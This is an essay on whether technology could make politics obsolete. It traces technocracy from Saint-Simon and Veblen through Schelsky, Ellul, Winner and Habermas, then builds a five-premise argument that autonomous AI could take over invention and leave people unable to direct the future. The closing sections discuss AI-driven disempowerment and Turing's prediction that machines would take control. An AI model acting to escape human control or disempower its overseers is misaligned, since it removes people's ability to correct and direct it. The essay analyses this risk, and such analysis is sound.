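# Whether Advanced Technology Could Make Politics Obsolete

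## What politics is, and three meanings of technocracy

Since the early nineteenth century, writers have asked whether science and technology could replace politics. Some hoped so, because they thought politicians ignorant and wasteful. Others feared that people would end up serving the machinery they had built. The question has come back with artificial intelligence (AI), especially autonomous AI, which plans and carries out long chains of work without a person deciding each step. If such systems did most of the inventing, planning and administering, there might be no person, elected or not, in charge of where society goes.

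People on every side of this argument use the word "technocracy" to mean quite different things. The political scientist Sophie Haring compares two German reference works in *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs?* (2010; roughly, "Rule of Experts or Rule of Technical Necessity?"). One defines technocracy as a form of rule in which scientifically trained experts in fact make the decisions. The other defines it as a system in which political decisions follow only the supposed requirements of modern technology. It is doubtful whether anyone rules under the second definition.

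### Politics, rule and human direction

Politics is how binding decisions are made among people who disagree about values and about who gets what. Suppose a growing city wants to dam a farming valley for its water. Engineers can work out how high the dam must be and how much water it will hold, but whether the city's need for water outweighs the farmers' claim to their land is a question of values. Someone still has to decide, and the decision binds both sides, including the one that loses.

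In a 1958 lecture at Oxford, Isaiah Berlin distinguished disagreements about ends from questions about means. *The Administration of Things*, the historian Ben Kafka's account of technocratic thought, opens with this lecture. Berlin held that where people agree about ends, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those as engineers or doctors settle an argument. If everyone, including the farmers who lived there, wanted a valley flooded, building the dam would be an entirely technical matter. Berlin thought such agreement belonged in the Garden of Eden. On his account, politics can be eliminated either by ending the disagreement or by taking the decision away from the people who disagree. Technocrats have generally promised the first, and their critics reply that they only do the second.

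Rule is a narrower idea. Haring uses the German word *Herrschaft* for a relation in which one group of people commands and another obeys. In liberal democracies, rule takes the milder form of setting general laws and norms, but people still set them.

Human direction is the ability of people, through any institution, to choose among possible futures and have their choice determine what happens. It does not require democracy, since a dictator who orders a dam and gets it built exercises human direction just as a parliament can. A parliament can also debate and vote properly without exercising any human direction, if the outcome is the same however it votes, so elections and ministers are poor evidence that anyone is directing anything.

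### Rule by experts

In the classical sense of technocracy, technically trained people govern because of what they know. Accounts of this idea usually start with Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825), a French count who fought in the American War of Independence and came home impressed by industry. In 1819 he published a parable about two losses. In the first, France loses its leading scientists, engineers, entrepreneurs and craftsmen in one day. He thought the nation would then be a body without a soul and would need at least a generation to recover. In the second, France keeps all these people but loses the king's brother, the court and the nobility, about 30,000 in all. The kind-hearted French would grieve, he wrote, but the state would suffer no political harm, since plenty of others could fill the vacant places. Saint-Simon faced a court charge over the parable (Lenin, 1968).

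Saint-Simon concluded that the incapable were governing the capable, and he wanted to reverse this. He would have had leading industrialists run the state, advised by councils of specialists. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, admired him but noted in *Socialism* (1880) that under this scheme manufacturers, merchants and bankers would become a kind of public official while keeping a "commanding and economically privileged position" over the workers, and that the bankers would direct all production by regulating credit.

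Engels also credited Saint-Simon with the idea of converting political rule over men into "an administration of things", and the phrase has been attributed to Saint-Simon ever since. Saint-Simon did hold that the action of man on man always does harm, and that an enlightened society needs only administration. But Kafka found that the formula came from Saint-Simon's younger collaborator Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1822 that "the government of things replaces that of men". Engels's rewording changed the meaning. Comte meant that people would be governed by "things", the laws and circumstances of social life, which scientists would discover and everyone would then have to follow, so that nobody's arbitrary will would count any longer. Engels meant that people would administer things. Once there is no class left to hold down, the state only has to manage goods and production, and Engels saw no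 need for experts to do it.

Comte's version is the more radical of the two. It comes close to a condition in which no one rules, although he still needed a class of experts to discover the laws. The French sociologist Raymond Aron, whom Kafka also quotes, objected to Engels's version on the grounds that anyone who wants to administer all objects must control all individuals at the same time. For example, whoever sets the timetable for releasing water from the dam is also instructing everybody downstream.

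The word itself, which joins the Greek words for skill and power, is younger. It appeared occasionally in the 1890s but is usually credited to William H. Smyth, a Californian engineer who used it in a series of articles in 1919. Jańczuk (2026), in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his definition: "Science, Technology, and specialized Skill coordinated in National Industrial Management". Elsewhere Smyth described technocracy as the rule of the people, made effective through their servants, the scientists and engineers, which is much more democratic than what his successors had in mind.

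The American economist Thorstein Veblen supplied the argument in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He reasoned that the owners and managers of industry did not understand the processes they controlled. They wanted profit, and often pursued it by limiting production to what the market would take at a good price, so machines and workers stood idle while people went without. Politicians made matters worse by obstructing industry to give one nation an advantage over another. Since only engineers knew how to run the industrial system, and everyone's material welfare depended on its running well, Veblen concluded that engineers should control it without reservation. He proposed a "practicable soviet of technicians" (a soviet is a council). A small group called the Technical Alliance, whose members included a chemist, an architect, a forester and a statistician, had already gathered around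 him in New York. It studied waste in American industry and broke up in 1921. Veblen had assumed that people with the training to govern would also want to, but, as Haring remarks, the technicians of his day disappointed him.

The idea had mass appeal only once, during the Great Depression. Howard Scott, a former member of the Alliance with a commanding manner and few scientific credentials, helped form a Committee on Technocracy at Columbia University in 1932. According to the Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0*, a history of the movement, universities, unions and civic leaders sent hundreds of letters, and newspapers closely followed what Scott said. The committee split in January 1933, and Scott continued with his own organisation, Technocracy Incorporated.

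Its central proposal was to abolish money. Technicians would measure all the energy available to the North American continent and divide what was left for consumption equally among the citizens. Each citizen would receive energy certificates, and the price of an article would be the energy used to make it. A certificate would carry its holder's name and an expiry date. Nobody could trade it, give it away or save it, and a purchase would cancel it, so the seller would gain nothing. Citizens would work four hours a day for four days and then have three days off. The organisation announced in 1938 that politicians would have no place in this system.

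Yet the certificates depended on political decisions. The plans gave everyone an equal share and set retirement at 45, and neither rule can be derived from measuring energy in joules. Both are decisions about who gets what, which Scott's engineers had made in advance and built into the unit of account.

Historians disagree about why the movement failed. The Brooklyn Rail emphasizes a speech Scott gave in January 1933 to four hundred bankers, economists and artists at a New York hotel, and to a radio audience, in which he told his critics little more than that time would tell. Jańczuk blames the later uniforms, salutes and strict hierarchy, which looked too much like fascism. Others point to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which offered relief without abolishing anything. The historian William Akin rejected that explanation and argued that the technocrats never produced a workable theory of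 how to bring about change. Akin's account fits the evidence best, since the New Deal and the bad speech would have hurt the movement less if it had had a plan for taking office. Scott's followers expected the price system to collapse on its own, first by 1937 and then before 1940. It did not, and membership declined steadily after 1948.

Even if they had won, some people would still have commanded and others obeyed. Haring makes this point about Saint-Simon and Veblen, and it applies to Scott as well. Rule by experts replaces politicians with engineers, whose claim to rule rests on their contribution to production instead of on birth or votes. Open bargaining between interests would have stopped, and ordinary citizens would have lost their say, supposedly for their own good. Rule by experts is a proposal about who should rule, so it cannot by itself show that rule could end.

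### Delegated expertise

Most people who talk of technocrats today mean something milder. The Brooklyn Rail notes that the word is an everyday catch-all for a "non-political expert". It usually refers to delegated expertise, in which an elected government hands some decisions to specialists and keeps the rest. Central banks are the standard example. The law sets a goal, such as stable prices, sometimes together with high employment, and the bank's officials choose the interest rate they think will reach it. Independent agencies that license medicines or supervise nuclear plants work in much the same way. In the valley example, the elected council votes to flood the valley and lets the engineers decide the height of the wall.

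Goals and means are not cleanly separate. A rise in interest rates that holds prices down may also put some people out of work, and it makes borrowers poorer and savers richer. A central bank that picks the means is therefore deciding, within limits, who gets what. It differs from Veblen's soviet because somebody else gave it the task and can take the task back. A legislature can rewrite the bank's mandate or decline to reappoint its governor. Sometimes this is very hard to do. The European Central Bank's mandate, for example, is in a treaty that the member states can amend only by unanimous agreement. But as long as the power to take the task back is real, delegating to experts is part of politics, and a large number of experts in government is not a sign that politics is ending.

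Appointing experts may even be a sign that politicians are getting their way. Haring observes that governments often choose experts because their advice will support a policy the government has already decided on, and that such experts gain little power from it. The political scientist Sheri Berman, cited in The Brooklyn Rail, adds that rule by unelected technocrats is easier to defend to an angry public than oligarchy is. When the Trump administration presented its peace plan for Gaza in 2025, it promised government by a "technocratic, apolitical" Palestinian committee, although who governs Gaza is a highly political question.

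### Literal technocracy

Literal technocracy is a condition in which technology sets society's course and no human, expert or otherwise, rules. Technology "rules" only in a loose sense, because it need not command anybody. People are constrained by technical necessity (*Sachzwang* in German), a technical situation that seems to allow only one workable response.

Fifty years after the valley was flooded, the city has tripled in size because of the water, and its hospitals and factories cannot run without it. When a crack appears in the dam, the council votes to repair it, but it could hardly have voted for anything else. No engineer ordered the repair, and the councillors who approved the dam did not choose a city of that size. If most public decisions were like this one, every government office could still be filled, but nobody would be ruling. Helmut Schelsky, a German sociologist, developed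 a model of a whole state that worked this way and called it the technical state.

Under literal technocracy, the ruler is no longer a person. Subjects can plead with a king or a board of engineers, bargain with them, vote them out or overthrow them, because these rulers have a will and interests. They can do none of this with a technical problem such as a crack in a dam. Haring explains that the question of what gives someone the right to rule also lapses, because nobody claims to be ruling and officials merely operate an apparatus that has to run properly. Experts lose their power too, because a specialist who finds the only workable answer has no more choice than the minister who signs it. Literal technocracy is therefore not a more extreme version of rule by experts, and a society could move towards it while its experts grew weaker. It also differs from giving an AI authority over policy,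 which people would have deliberately chosen to do.

Haring reports an objection by the political scientist Martin Greiffenhagen, who argued that a measure seems necessary only to people who already share certain values. The repair is unavoidable for people who want the city to stay where it is and keep its size. Someone who would rather see the population move away and the valley restored sees the repair as an expensive choice. Even if only one person holds this view, the disagreement is about goals, so calculating the stresses in the wall will not settle it.

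### Three ways politics could become obsolete

The claim that technology could make politics obsolete may therefore mean at least three things, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

Politics could be *unneeded* because something else decides better. People would still be able to decide for themselves but would have no reason to. This was the hope of the 1930s, and it rests on a belief that the political scientist Robert Putnam found typical of technocrats. In Jańczuk's summary of his work, they think that most conflicts come from misinformation and that reasoning can resolve them. If so, better knowledge would leave people less to disagree about. The claim therefore depends on what they would still disagree about once they knew all the facts. If Berlin was right, better knowledge would settle disagreements about means but not about ends.

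Politics could be *powerless*, because its decisions no longer change anything. People still disagree, and may care a great deal, but the outcome is the same whoever wins. This claim does not imply that decisions get better, and technology might take a terrible course. A single clear case of a government or company stopping or redirecting an important technology, despite strong pressure to continue, would count heavily against the claim. Laws and speeches alone would not, since a powerless parliament can produce both.

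Politics could also be *emptied*, with a few people making the decisions and presenting them as technical. From the outside this looks much like powerlessness, because officials announce that there is no alternative and the public stops arguing, even though there was an alternative and somebody rejected it. Haring notes that governments often defend their reforms as forced on them by circumstances, and she holds that in practice the appeal to necessity serves mainly to justify a programme and hide the ideology behind it. A favourite illustration of Technocracy Incorporated shows that even a small design choice can hide a decision in this way. Passengers insist on riding on the dangerous outer platform of a streetcar despite laws and fines, so the engineers build a streetcar without a platform. This solves the problem without an argument, but someone still decided that passengers should not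 ride there, and the passengers no longer have a fine or law they can challenge.

Few people would mind about the platform, but they might mind if the owners of a powerful AI system used its design to settle larger matters in the same way. Human direction would then be fully intact, but very few people would take part in it. This differs considerably in practice from powerlessness, where voters gain nothing by replacing the members of a parliament that cannot change anything. When a few people decide in secret, there is somebody to remove, if voters can find out who it is.

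## The view that technical necessity already leaves nobody ruling

Helmut Schelsky thought that a minister who says there is no alternative might be telling the truth, though opponents usually suspect that somebody chose the policy and won't admit it. In March 1961 he gave a lecture, "Man in Scientific Civilisation", to a research association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The lecture was mainly about the position of human beings in an industrial world, and it discussed the state only as an illustration. But that illustration, the technical state, gave new direction to a German debate about technocracy that lasted into the early 1970s.

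Schelsky belonged to a group of conservative thinkers that included Hans Freyer and Arnold Gehlen. In *Stuttgart 21*, an essay on the long life of their ideas, Hacke (2011) recalls that they hoped for a national revolution in the 1930s and became involved with National Socialism. After the war they kept their doubts about democracy and declared the age of political ideas over. Hacke suggests they may have been compensating for their own errors. That motive would not make their argument wrong, but it may help explain how they could believe political ideas were finished during the Cold War, which was partly a conflict about ideas.

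### From technique to the technical state

Schelsky started from Gehlen's view of humans as poorly equipped animals that make tools to compensate for the organs they lack. A tool serves a purpose its user already has. Schelsky argued that modern technique is above all a way of thinking. Someone who thinks technically breaks an object or action down into elements that do not occur separately in nature, then recombines them for the greatest possible effect. People can do this with almost anything, and Schelsky counted psychology and the study of organisation as techniques alongside engineering.

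If effectiveness is the only criterion, every problem should have one best solution, which Schelsky called, in English, the "best one way". Science has not yet found it in most fields, so experts write competing reports and politicians can still choose between them. Schelsky expected this choice to disappear as science improved and fewer options remained defensible.

Schelsky also gave a reason why people cannot simply stop. Every technical success changes how people live and so creates a social or psychological problem. Because a technical arrangement caused the problem, he thought, only another technical arrangement can solve it, and the solution changes people's lives again. He called this circle the "inner law" of scientific civilisation. It makes long-range planning impossible, because people can prepare only for the next problem and cannot foresee what it will be. Haring points out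 that such a future is open only in the sense that nobody controls it.

In a state that works this way, a statesman analyses, designs, plans and implements, but does not decide. Schelsky wrote that "nobody 'rules' here any more" and that an apparatus is running that only needs to be operated properly. Parliament checks that the measures are technically sound. Politicians still have to persuade the public to accept measures that are necessary anyway, which Schelsky regarded as a stopgap while the technical state is imperfect.

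Schelsky held that the technical state develops inside the old one through the use of more and more scientific techniques, without a revolution, a new constitution or an ideological conversion. Elections, ministries and parliaments can remain as "empty shells". The technical state removes the substance of democracy, in his words, "without being anti-democratic".

This is the purest model of literal technocracy, but Schelsky did not call it that because, as Haring explains, the word implies that somebody rules. In his model nobody does, not even the experts who eventually take over the politicians' posts. Schelsky saw technology as human work rather than a foreign power that had seized control, and he thought people submit to constraints they have produced themselves.

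### A power grid in Schelsky's terms

Electricity supply shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a town around 1900 wants electric light. Engineers divide the task into generating current, carrying it, switching it and metering it, and look for the combination that delivers the most light for the money. One large station is cheaper than several small ones. Joining the town's network to its neighbours' is cheaper still, because they can share reserve capacity.

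When electricity becomes cheap, families in the town buy refrigerators, the waterworks installs electric pumps, and the hospital fills with machines that stop without power. A power cut, once an inconvenience, can now kill people. This is a social problem, but nobody will solve it by persuading the town to give up running water. The town needs reserve stations, forecasts of demand, and perhaps a tariff that gets people to do their washing at night, which Schelsky would also have counted as a technique. Each improvement makes it safe for the town to depend on the grid a little more.

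Electricity generation has to match consumption from one second to the next, and a parliamentary vote cannot change that. If engineers forecast that a region will run short of power in four winters' time without a new transmission line, the minister can either approve the line or take the blame for the blackouts, so she approves it. Parliament debates the line, a committee goes through the engineers' figures, and the ministry prints a leaflet explaining why the region needs it. On Schelsky's account, these proceedings are empty shells because the forecast had already settled the matter.

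### Ellul and technique that adds to itself

The French social theorist Jacques Ellul had reached a similar view some years earlier. His main book came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean any method people have worked out rationally for the greatest efficiency, so a filing system or an advertising campaign counts as much as a machine.

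Ellul held that technique is self-augmenting. Techniques depend on one another, so a change in one makes people change others, and these changes lead to more. Faster trains need better signals, which need better-trained staff, so the railway has to improve its training. Thousands of people contribute to the result, but none of them planned it. One of Ellul's own examples was power networks. He argued that separate networks cost more and cause practical difficulties, so they cannot stay separate for long, and interconnection "is demanded by all technical men".

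Ellul also argued that people no longer choose between techniques. The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, quotes his claim that a human being "can decide only in favor of the technique that gives the maximum efficiency". Ellul denied that this was choosing, since a machine could do the same. People still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, he wrote, but they no longer ask what these words mean or would require, so the words don't affect what anyone does. This argument does not depend on Schelsky's best solution. Even where several courses are open, people who have lost any working idea of what they want can compare them only by efficiency.

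Ellul expected the state to gain central control of all these techniques, with a small elite of technicians close to power. But these experts are as constrained as Schelsky's, since there is generally only one reasonable solution for them to recommend. A politician may ignore it at his own risk.

### Winner and the adjustment of ends to means

Winner adopted much of this view, but he wrote that the car of society still has a driver, although the relation between driver and car is no longer what people assume. They assume that a person starts with an aim, picks a tool, uses it, and judges the result by that aim. Winner argued that in large technical systems the order is often reversed. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

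School testing is one of his examples. A computer can score only what a pupil marks in the squares of a test sheet. American pupils who wanted to go to college therefore spent much of their last school year practising for such tests, and elementary writing skills declined, although nobody had decided that writing mattered less. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers said that schools would not value writing if the test did not require it.

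In large systems the cause is their dependence on things their managers do not control, such as fuel, customers and laws. Interruptions are expensive, so managers try to control these things, including the purposes the system is supposed to serve. Winner described five ways of doing this. A company can escape the market by buying its suppliers or signing long contracts. It can gain influence over its regulator. An organisation that has completed its task can look for another, as NASA did after the Moon landings. It can also advertise to create demand for whatever it can produce, or announce a threat or shortage to justify expanding. Power companies did both in the 1970s, spending millions on advertisements for luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

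Winner therefore redefined technocracy. In his sense, it does not need experts in power, because a voter with no training can see that the region needs more electricity and draw the obvious conclusion. Unlike Ellul, he thought that large systems were strong enough to resist being absorbed by the state, and that they put pressure on the government rather than the reverse. He also thought it made little difference who owned them. In 1918, for example, Lenin described the Taylor system, an American method of analysing and speeding up factory work, as a combination of refined capitalist brutality and great scientific achievements. He still urged Soviet Russia to adopt all that was valuable in it, which meant postponing the higher goals of communism.

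These cases show that purposes can drift, but they are weaker evidence that nobody rules. In most of them, some people clearly gain, such as the managers of a power company that wants to grow. Winner mentions that the aircraft maker Lockheed paid millions in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands. A company would hardly bribe officials who had no choice about which aircraft to buy. Winner answers that different people in the same positions would do much the same. That may be true, but he did not carry out the test he suggested, which was to work out how much of the American federal budget reflected purposes that society had chosen and how much reflected the needs of the systems.

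### The loss of agency in complex systems

Winner's other argument is about knowledge. Specialists build and run a modern society's systems, but each understands only a small part, and everyone takes the rest on trust. Winner therefore doubted that anyone can direct the whole towards a shared purpose.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom saw no great problem here. He argued that if every important value has some agency to look after it, and policies change only in small steps, the agencies' bargains can add up to a sensible result that none of them planned. Winner replied that Lindblom was relying on an invisible hand, and that a long series of small adjustments had also produced the confusion of the modern city. Winner's reply shows that the result may be bad, but not that people could not have changed it.

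A better example of the loss of agency is the German mobilisation of 1 August 1914, which Winner takes from the historian Barbara Tuchman. Kaiser Wilhelm II had already ordered the army to mobilise when he heard that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moving a single army corps took 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and all forty corps followed a timetable that had taken a year to prepare. Moltke answered that "it cannot be done", which left the emperor believing that he could not redirect the mobilisation he had ordered.

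Tuchman also cites evidence that the plan could have been halted. Winner mentions this only briefly, since it was no comfort to the Kaiser at the time, but it changes what the case proves. If the trains could have stopped, the Kaiser gave way to a general's judgement that he was unable to check, not to technical necessity. He could not tell the difference, and a minister would find it just as hard when her engineers say that only a new line will do.

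Complexity also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. In the late 1960s, a presidential panel examining the American Department of Defense often could not find where officials had made important decisions. After the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers argued that he was too small a part of the army to be at fault, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening. Winner observes that both closeness to the deed and distance from it served as excuses. Voters likewise have trouble removing the people responsible if nobody can say who they are.

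### Whether there is one best solution

Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie* (roughly, "The 'Technical State' as Ideology and Utopia"), disputed the model's first step, arguing that even the simplest technical problems have several solutions. When social scientists call one solution technically best, they usually mean, without noticing it, that it is the most profitable under existing conditions.

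The minister's new transmission line is an example. The region could also get through the fourth winter with a gas-fired station near the city, subsidies for insulating houses, or payments to factories that shut down on cold evenings. One of these may be cheapest, another quickest, and another cleanest. Engineers can calculate all of this, but the ranking depends on how much weight someone gives to money, speed and clean air. Better science need not shorten the list, since research also turns up new options. Haring adds that scientists work by trial and error and have to be ready to revise their findings, so science is not approaching a final best solution.

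Greven's next objection is that people still disagree about values and about who gets what. Engineers can compare machines on a common scale, efficiency, but no such scale exists for people's values, and no technology has ended the conflict over scarce goods. He thought governments had devoted enormous resources to private cars because of a mixture of social preferences and political decisions, and he doubted that any technical law had led them to do so. He recommended explaining the development of weapons by asking who benefits.

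Greven thought Schelsky had also misdescribed democracy. Schelsky imagined a single will of the people, which a single correct solution could replace. For Greven, democracy is a process in which people who disagree try to get as much of their own way as they can, and a correct solution cannot replace that process. He used the same argument against radical critics of technology. Some of them held that certain technologies fall outside ordinary politics because their risks are incalculable, but Greven replied that somebody still has to decide whether to use those technologies.

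A defender of Schelsky could answer that Greven's examples are about how people choose a technology, whereas the circle is about what happens afterwards. Governments once had a choice about cars, but a family that now lives thirty kilometres from the nearest job has much less choice, and so does the council that maintains its road. This reply is fair, but it saves only part of the thesis. When lives depend on a grid, the government has to do something before the fourth winter, but it still has to choose what to do, and that choice involves people's values and who gets what share.

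States sometimes refuse to do what is technically possible, which is a further difficulty for Schelsky's view. Haring points to Germany, which severely restricted embryonic stem cell research for ethical reasons although scientists were able to do it. She expects that Schelsky would have called the restriction temporary, and notes that he could have cited Germany's later relaxation of the rules. But if every refusal counts as a delay, no event could show that he was wrong. Greven complained that Schelsky prided himself on an empirical sociology yet exempted his main premise, the autonomous development of technology, from any test.

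### Whether necessity hides somebody's interests

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas agreed with more of Schelsky's description than Greven did. In *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, a lecture in Yugoslavia, Habermas (1968) separated technical questions from practical ones, by which he meant questions about which norms people should live by. Berlin had separated means from ends in much the same way. Habermas argued that Western governments, having taken on preventing economic crises, now dealt almost entirely with technical questions, and that their purpose was "just to keep the system going".

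But the technical tasks come from the economic system, and citizens who debated that system openly might ask why private owners should direct investment at all. The arrangement is therefore stable only while most people stay out of politics in return for income and leisure. Habermas argued that people accept this because technology and science have become an ideology. Economic growth depends on technical progress, which seems to follow its own laws, so government seems to have no choice but to do what progress requires. Habermas insisted that social interests still determine the direction, functions and pace of technical progress.

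He called this belief a "glassy background ideology". It contains less illusion than older ideologies because it includes no promise of a good life, and it is harder to resist because it removes the question of what a good life would be. In the grid example, the public would hear a lot about the coming shortage but nothing about whether the region wants the factories causing it.

Habermas wrote that the interests he saw behind technical necessity had become identical with an interest in maintaining the system, and could no longer be clearly assigned to a class. This brings him closer to Schelsky than the word "ideology" suggests, since a system that serves no identifiable group is hard to distinguish from an apparatus that nobody rules. Their remaining difference is about what citizens could do. Schelsky thought public debate would change nothing, while Habermas thought the system's need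 to prevent it was a weak point.

The philosopher Hermann Lübbe thought the model was only ever a thought experiment. As Hacke summarises him, specialists prepare plans and options, but the decision remains political because even experts must win the consent of voters. This describes the constitution accurately, but Schelsky had said that the constitution would stay the same.

Greven's explanation of why the thesis appeals to people is more useful. People close to power say they have no choice in order to protect themselves from criticism, while everyone else experiences politics as interference in their lives over which they have no say. Both the claim and the experience make it easy to believe that nobody has a choice, and neither has much to do with technology.

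### What survives of the argument

Stuttgart 21, a plan to move Stuttgart's main railway station underground, shows how this can happen. In October 2006 the state parliament approved it by 115 votes to 15, with only the Greens against. According to Hacke, those in charge had excluded critical experts from the start and refused to consider alternative plans. The federal government, the state, the city and the national railway company were all involved, the European Union contributed money, and it became unclear who was chiefly responsible. Hacke concludes that the participants apparently came to believe they were carrying out an anonymous necessity. Then so many citizens of Stuttgart protested that they unsettled the whole country. Schelsky's theory did not allow for such protests.

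The necessity in Stuttgart was at least partly artificial, because people had removed the alternatives. A few people seem to have taken the choice out of politics. But if Hacke is right about what the participants believed, they had lost sight of that choice themselves and were not simply hiding it from the public. A country therefore behaves like a technical state when officials stop looking for alternatives and nobody can say who made the decision, even if no technical law compels it to.

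Schelsky was right, then, that the outward forms of democracy prove little and that they can become empty without a conspiracy. His circle also reflects the fact that early choices make later ones more expensive, as the town's choice of electric pumps did, and that people make the early ones when they know least about what will follow.

But his conclusion fails because an expensive alternative is still an alternative. How much freedom a society has lost in this way is a matter of degree, and it differs from one technology to another. The minister cannot realistically choose a region without electricity, but she can still decide who has to live beside the pylons and whether to connect the next factory.

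## The view that autonomous AI could take over invention and the future

Schelsky's technical state depended on engineers to invent new techniques and officials to put them into operation, so it would have stopped if enough of them had stopped work. Autonomous AI might remove this dependence. If it could invent, plan and administer without people, technical change could continue even if nobody wanted it, and those who disliked its course might have no way to interrupt it.

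### The argument in five premises

Several writers have contributed to the argument that this could happen, and few of them hold all of it. It has five premises.

1. AI can do the work of invention, including the design of better AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued this in 1965, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how fast it could happen.
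2. AI will then invent faster than people can assess the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold this as well.
3. States and firms that wait for human judgement lose to those that do not. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out the underlying theory in 2015.
4. States and firms that no longer need people stop answering to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue this for the economy, culture and the state.
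5. The loss is hard to undo. Kulveit and colleagues call it "effectively irreversible", and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe technologies that could make it so.

If all five premises are true, the result is literal technocracy. The premises about invention concern what machines can do, and the evidence for them is fairly good. The rest of the argument depends on how governments, companies and citizens respond, which is much harder to predict.

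### Machines that design machines

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

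People often repeat the conclusion without the proviso, which changes its meaning. If the machine is docile, people give up the work of inventing but can still decide what they want invented. Alan Turing, who had worked with Good on breaking German codes, was less hopeful. He predicted that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as quoted in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any mental task).

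Good's reasoning shows that one improvement could lead to another, but not that the improvements would continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including the Xerox researchers designing the next photocopier, but the effect ended almost immediately. For AI software to improve itself at an accelerating rate, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even.

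MacAskill and Moorhouse's main estimate does not depend on such a loop. On figures from early 2025, the computation used to train the largest AI models was growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these trends made training more than ten times as effective each year. The computation available for running finished models was growing about 2.5 times a year. If companies used all of these gains to run more copies of equally capable models, the number of AI researchers would multiply by 25 each year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI research effort would grow 600 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match all human research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one.

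More researchers do not bring a proportional increase in discoveries. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent on A is negative because people find the easy ideas first. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

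For technology to advance ten times faster than this for ten years, fitting a century of progress into a decade, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year, because ideas become harder to find ten times faster. Over the decade, effort must therefore rise about 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4^10). In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, or almost ten-millionfold in a decade.

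One objection is that research also needs laboratories and time. More AI researchers would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to ten-thousandfold, though that figure is a guess. Their scenario still easily exceeds it, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. In a footnote, however, they consider a model in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. In that model, the ten-millionfold increase speeds up progress only a little more than tenfold, and they admit that the case is no longer clear.

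The premise about invention could still hold despite this uncertainty, because it does not require AI to take over every field. Progress could become explosive in mathematics and computer science but only slightly faster in particle physics, which depends on large, slow experiments.

### More designs than anyone can study

Faster AI would not speed up human thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the century from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce meetings of its advisers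 15 days in advance, and its meeting on the first COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

Suppose that AI in some country designs new industrial materials, and a panel of experts studies how each one would affect the workers who handle it, the rivers near the factory and the town that makes the material it replaces. At first AI produces 100 designs a month, which is as many as the panel can study. Monthly output then doubles every six months while the panel stays the same size, so the panel quickly falls behind.

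| Months since the start | New designs that month | Share the panel can study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 200 | 50% |
| 12 | 400 | 25% |
| 24 | 1,600 | 6.3% |
| 36 | 6,400 | 1.6% |

Over the three years, AI produces about 51,000 designs and the panel studies 3,600. The backlog would take the panel another forty years to clear. Expanding the panel by 4% a year, the rate at which human research effort grows, would hardly help, since it would study 112 designs a month at the end instead of 100.

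People still have the power to decide, however, because the government can ban factories from using any design the panel has not studied. This keeps humans in charge of the direction but limits use to 100 designs a month, leaving the other 6,300 unused. The country may not lose much, because a few designs probably contain most of the benefit and the panel could study those first. But at that volume, an AI system would have to pick those few out of the 6,400, so the panel would be choosing among futures that AI had selected for it.

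The panel could also check designs at random. If it found nothing harmful among 100, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of that month's designs were harmful. That would be less reassuring for new chemicals than for screws, because 3% of 6,400 designs is 192, and one harmful chemical might poison a river.

People do not have to study every design to direct what happens. A parliament can ban lead in petrol without reading every refinery's recipe, and one general rule can settle thousands of cases. Lawmakers must know what kind of harm to look for, which gets harder as the designs become less familiar. Even so, a country that cannot keep up with its own inventions can refuse to use them. It loses human direction only if something forces it to use them anyway, so the argument depends on the premise that competition would do this.

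### Why those who wait might lose

Suppose a neighbouring country has no cap. Over the three years it can use fourteen times as many new materials. Its factories win orders that would have gone to the capped country's factories, and its army gets lighter armour and longer-range drones. The capped country's government comes under pressure to approve designs faster, and the quickest way is to stop studying them.

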